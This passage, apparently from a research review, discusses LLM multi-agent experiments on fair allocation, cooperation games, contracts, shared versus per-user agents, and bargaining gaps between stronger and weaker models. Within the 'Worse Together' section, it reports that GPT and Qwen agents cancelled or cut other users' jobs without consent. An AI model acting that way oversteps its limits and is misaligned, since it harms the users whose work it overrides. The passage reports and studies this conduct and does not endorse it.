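Han and colleagues also multiplied all the penalties by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. Such scaling gives neither a selfish agent nor a maximin agent a reason to change its choice. Yet Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at the smallest scale and in 91% when the penalties were doubled. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37% and 45%. A cooperation rate measured at a single scale is therefore poor evidence of a stable concern for others.

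*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign that equal sharing can be a habit. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund misses its target of 120 units, there is a known risk that everyone loses what they have kept. Four of the five models contributed close to 20 units, an equal share of the target, at every risk level above zero.

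A group with a maximin objective would behave differently, because at a risk of 10%, paying nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average, while paying equal shares leaves each with only 20. Strong risk aversion could explain paying at that risk, but four of the five models paid even when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. Deleting hints about an equal split from the prompt didn't reduce their payments. Adding to a neutrally worded prompt that only the agent's own payoff mattered cut Claude Haiku 4.5's zero-risk payment from 18 units to 0.3, but the model still paid about 20 at a risk of 10%.

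Exact equal shares are also fragile. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups in which one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the others had left no margin for a shortfall. Groups made up entirely of Qwen agents failed in the same way, so the Qwen agent was unlikely to be strategically exploiting the others.

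Unfamiliar partners were also a problem in a 2024 contest. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that some agents negotiated moderately well, but agents struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. An egalitarian agent would need both skills if its partners didn't share its aim.

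### Telling an agent to be fair

A short instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. Han and colleagues told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Qwen3-235B cooperated in about 7% of its decisions when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. Grok also cooperated more when told it was selfish. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so these models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the interrogator. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction worked as intended at most penalty scales but backfired when no penalty was above 1.

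More detailed instructions were also unreliable in the experiment that comes closest to testing an egalitarian objective. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents debated how to divide beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing time among eight hospital patients. One agent drew on reference documents about an ethical framework, while the other had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by age, race and similar traits. After three rounds, each agent submitted its own allocation. The experiment consisted of 600 debates and used two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

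Each patient's score is the fraction of their needs that received any resources. The Rawlsian measure is the lowest of these scores. In the paper's sample group, for example, five patients need intensive care but there are only three beds. This measure is highest when the two patients with four needs each go without beds, because three quarters of their needs are still met. The utilitarian measure adds up all the patients' scores, weighted by their chances of survival. The table shows the first agent's results when its partner had no framework.

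| Framework given to the agent | Lowest patient score | Utilitarian measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rawlsian | 0.668 | 4.938 |
| Utilitarian | 0.504 | 5.170 |
| Egalitarian | 0.673 | 5.107 |
| Care ethics | 0.703 | 5.395 |
| Prioritarian | 0.743 | 5.541 |

The prioritarian agent, whose framework gives extra weight to disadvantaged patients, scored higher than the Rawlsian agent on the Rawlsian measure and higher than the utilitarian agent on the utilitarian measure. Chaki and colleagues suggest that the models have a built-in leaning towards prioritarianism. A simpler explanation is that reading about a principle doesn't teach an agent how to calculate the best allocation. The models in Gallego's Cleanup experiments, by contrast, could revise their programs in response to a numerical score, and they raised the lowest return.

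Chaki and colleagues connect the limits of debate to Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
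- No single person's ranking always decides.

The appeal to Arrow's theorem is unconvincing. The theorem applies when a rule can use only each person's ranking, whereas the hospital measures compare how well different patients do. D'Aspremont and Gevers showed that, with such comparisons, leximin and the utilitarian sum both produce consistent rankings without a dictator. The frameworks' disagreement over allocations is an ordinary conflict between goals. The theorem also can't explain why an agent with a single framework falls short on that framework's own measure, because there is nothing to combine.

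They also argue that debate can produce a fairer joint allocation than either agent would reach alone. But their main results come from scoring each agent's final allocation separately. With a discriminatory partner, the lowest patient score was 0.593 in the Rawlsian agent's allocation and 0.061 in the partner's, so the two were still far apart. The patients' outcomes would depend on whose allocation the hospital used.

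This is direct evidence that an instruction to follow Rawls may not produce maximin behaviour, at least in these two models. It is much weaker evidence about agents whose users have conflicting interests, because no patient had an agent of their own.

### Contracts and unequal power

Rules can protect a weaker party even when the agents have no egalitarian aim. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where two copies of a model cross a small board. A player gives up a chip of the matching colour for each square it enters, and almost all its chips are one colour. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip; otherwise it scores nothing. On half of the 80 boards, one player can reach the goal alone while the other needs help.

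Players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. On average, they failed to make 32% of the promised payments, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The researchers then let players negotiate a pre-game contract listing which squares each would pay for. A program made the payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero.

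These contracts raised the combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum across six models and all the boards. On the unequal boards, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. In contract theory, by contrast, an agent that proposes the terms can take the whole gain.

The models may have made generous deals only because they bargained poorly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player often failed to identify how a contract could benefit it, and settled for an even exchange of squares. When contracts transferred points instead, which makes a one-sided deal easier to find, only one player received any points on 39% of the unequal boards. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points net. More capable models might therefore leave the weaker side with less. A selfish user in the stronger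 position would also have little reason to accept a contract that brings them nothing.

The form of the contract mattered too. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted during the game. With the ordinary-language contract, the players seemed to rely too much on the agreement and made too few further trades. Most of these results come from a single run per board, and different models never played each other.

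Rules can also remove the conditions that keep sharing fair. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model draw on a pool that doubles after each round, up to $120. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point but reduces every agent's share of what remains by 0.75, so the agent gains 0.25 overall and each of the other three loses 0.75.

When all four agents had the same rights, GPT-5 preserved the shared pool for 12 rounds in all five runs. When one agent could act last and take as much as it liked, the pool collapsed in every GPT-5 run, though GPT-4o still preserved it every time. Across the six models in Borah's main comparison, giving one agent this power reduced the survival rate by an average of 77%, and by 87% if that agent could also lie about the size of the pool. Apparent restraint among equals is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when its user has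 more power. No agent had an egalitarian objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented the collapse.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user?

A single agent that serves everyone is close to the planner in earlier sections. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such an agent with teams in which each user had their own. They used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

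- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs, which is too small for all of them.
- Four programmers each want a fix included in a software release, but there is too little testing capacity to finish them all in time.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which also has to rebook anyone it moves.
- Personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip in which one user has a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

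The table shows average results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The agents in a team could message one another. The figures for the first two settings are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent cases in which the clinic saw the patient in time and rebooked anyone it had moved.

| Setting | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
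| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI jobs | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the personal-assistant setting, the shared agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams did. In the clinic, the gap was largest for GPT-5.6-sol when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. The shared agent succeeded in 93% of cases and the team in 57%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 97% and 93%.

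Conflicting interests explain only part of the agents' failures. In the personal-assistant setting, users' requests almost always reached the agent placing the order, but it often ordered before the request had entered its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in a rerun without the check. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. A maximin objective would not have helped agents that ordered before reading the requests.

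In the AI-jobs setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. With an instruction to put the most valuable jobs first, teams with a leader beat the shared agent when there were four or eight users.

In the same setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario. Opus 5 also spread results among users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did.

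Most of these results are only suggestive about egalitarian objectives. The main scores in the first two settings measure total value, so they could rise while the worst-served user got nothing. The special requests are more relevant because they show whether a group takes account of one person's need. Paliskara and colleagues did not test a leader or a shared agent instructed to help whoever was doing worst. A shared agent would depend on users' accounts of their needs, which they might exaggerate, and no user would have an agent loyal only to them.

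### Do users with weaker models get worse deals?

When each user has their own agent, some users will have better agents than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested the effect of this difference with real goods. In December 2025, Claude agents spent a week buying and selling for 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

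Anthropic also varied which model represented the participants, without telling them. According to Demystify's *Project Deal*, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the four parallel markets, while in the other two about half the participants had Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item, Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, and Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. The average deal was worth about $22, so the price differences come to 11% or 12%.

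The newsletter AI Analyse reports a larger gap when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent. The average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The items may have differed between the two groups, so this comparison is less reliable. Participants with the weaker model didn't clearly notice their disadvantage, and a user who doesn't know that their agent is bargaining badly has no reason to replace it.

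The experiment involved one company's staff and two of its models, and the stakes were small. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulated consumer markets, where users of less capable agents lost significant amounts of money to stronger agents.

A buyer who overpays by $2.45 transfers that amount to the seller. The transfer leaves team reward unchanged but lowers a maximin objective if the buyer is the worse-off party. Weaker models can also reduce the total gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in simulated supply-chain bargaining, the most capable models captured 98.9% of the possible joint gain, mid-tier models 96.4%, and the weakest 91.0%. These figures don't show how the two sides divided the gain.

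*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A basic service would help only if its agents bargained nearly as well as the best ones on the market. Matching by ability would protect users with weak agents from stronger ones, but would stop them from buying anything from users with strong agents.
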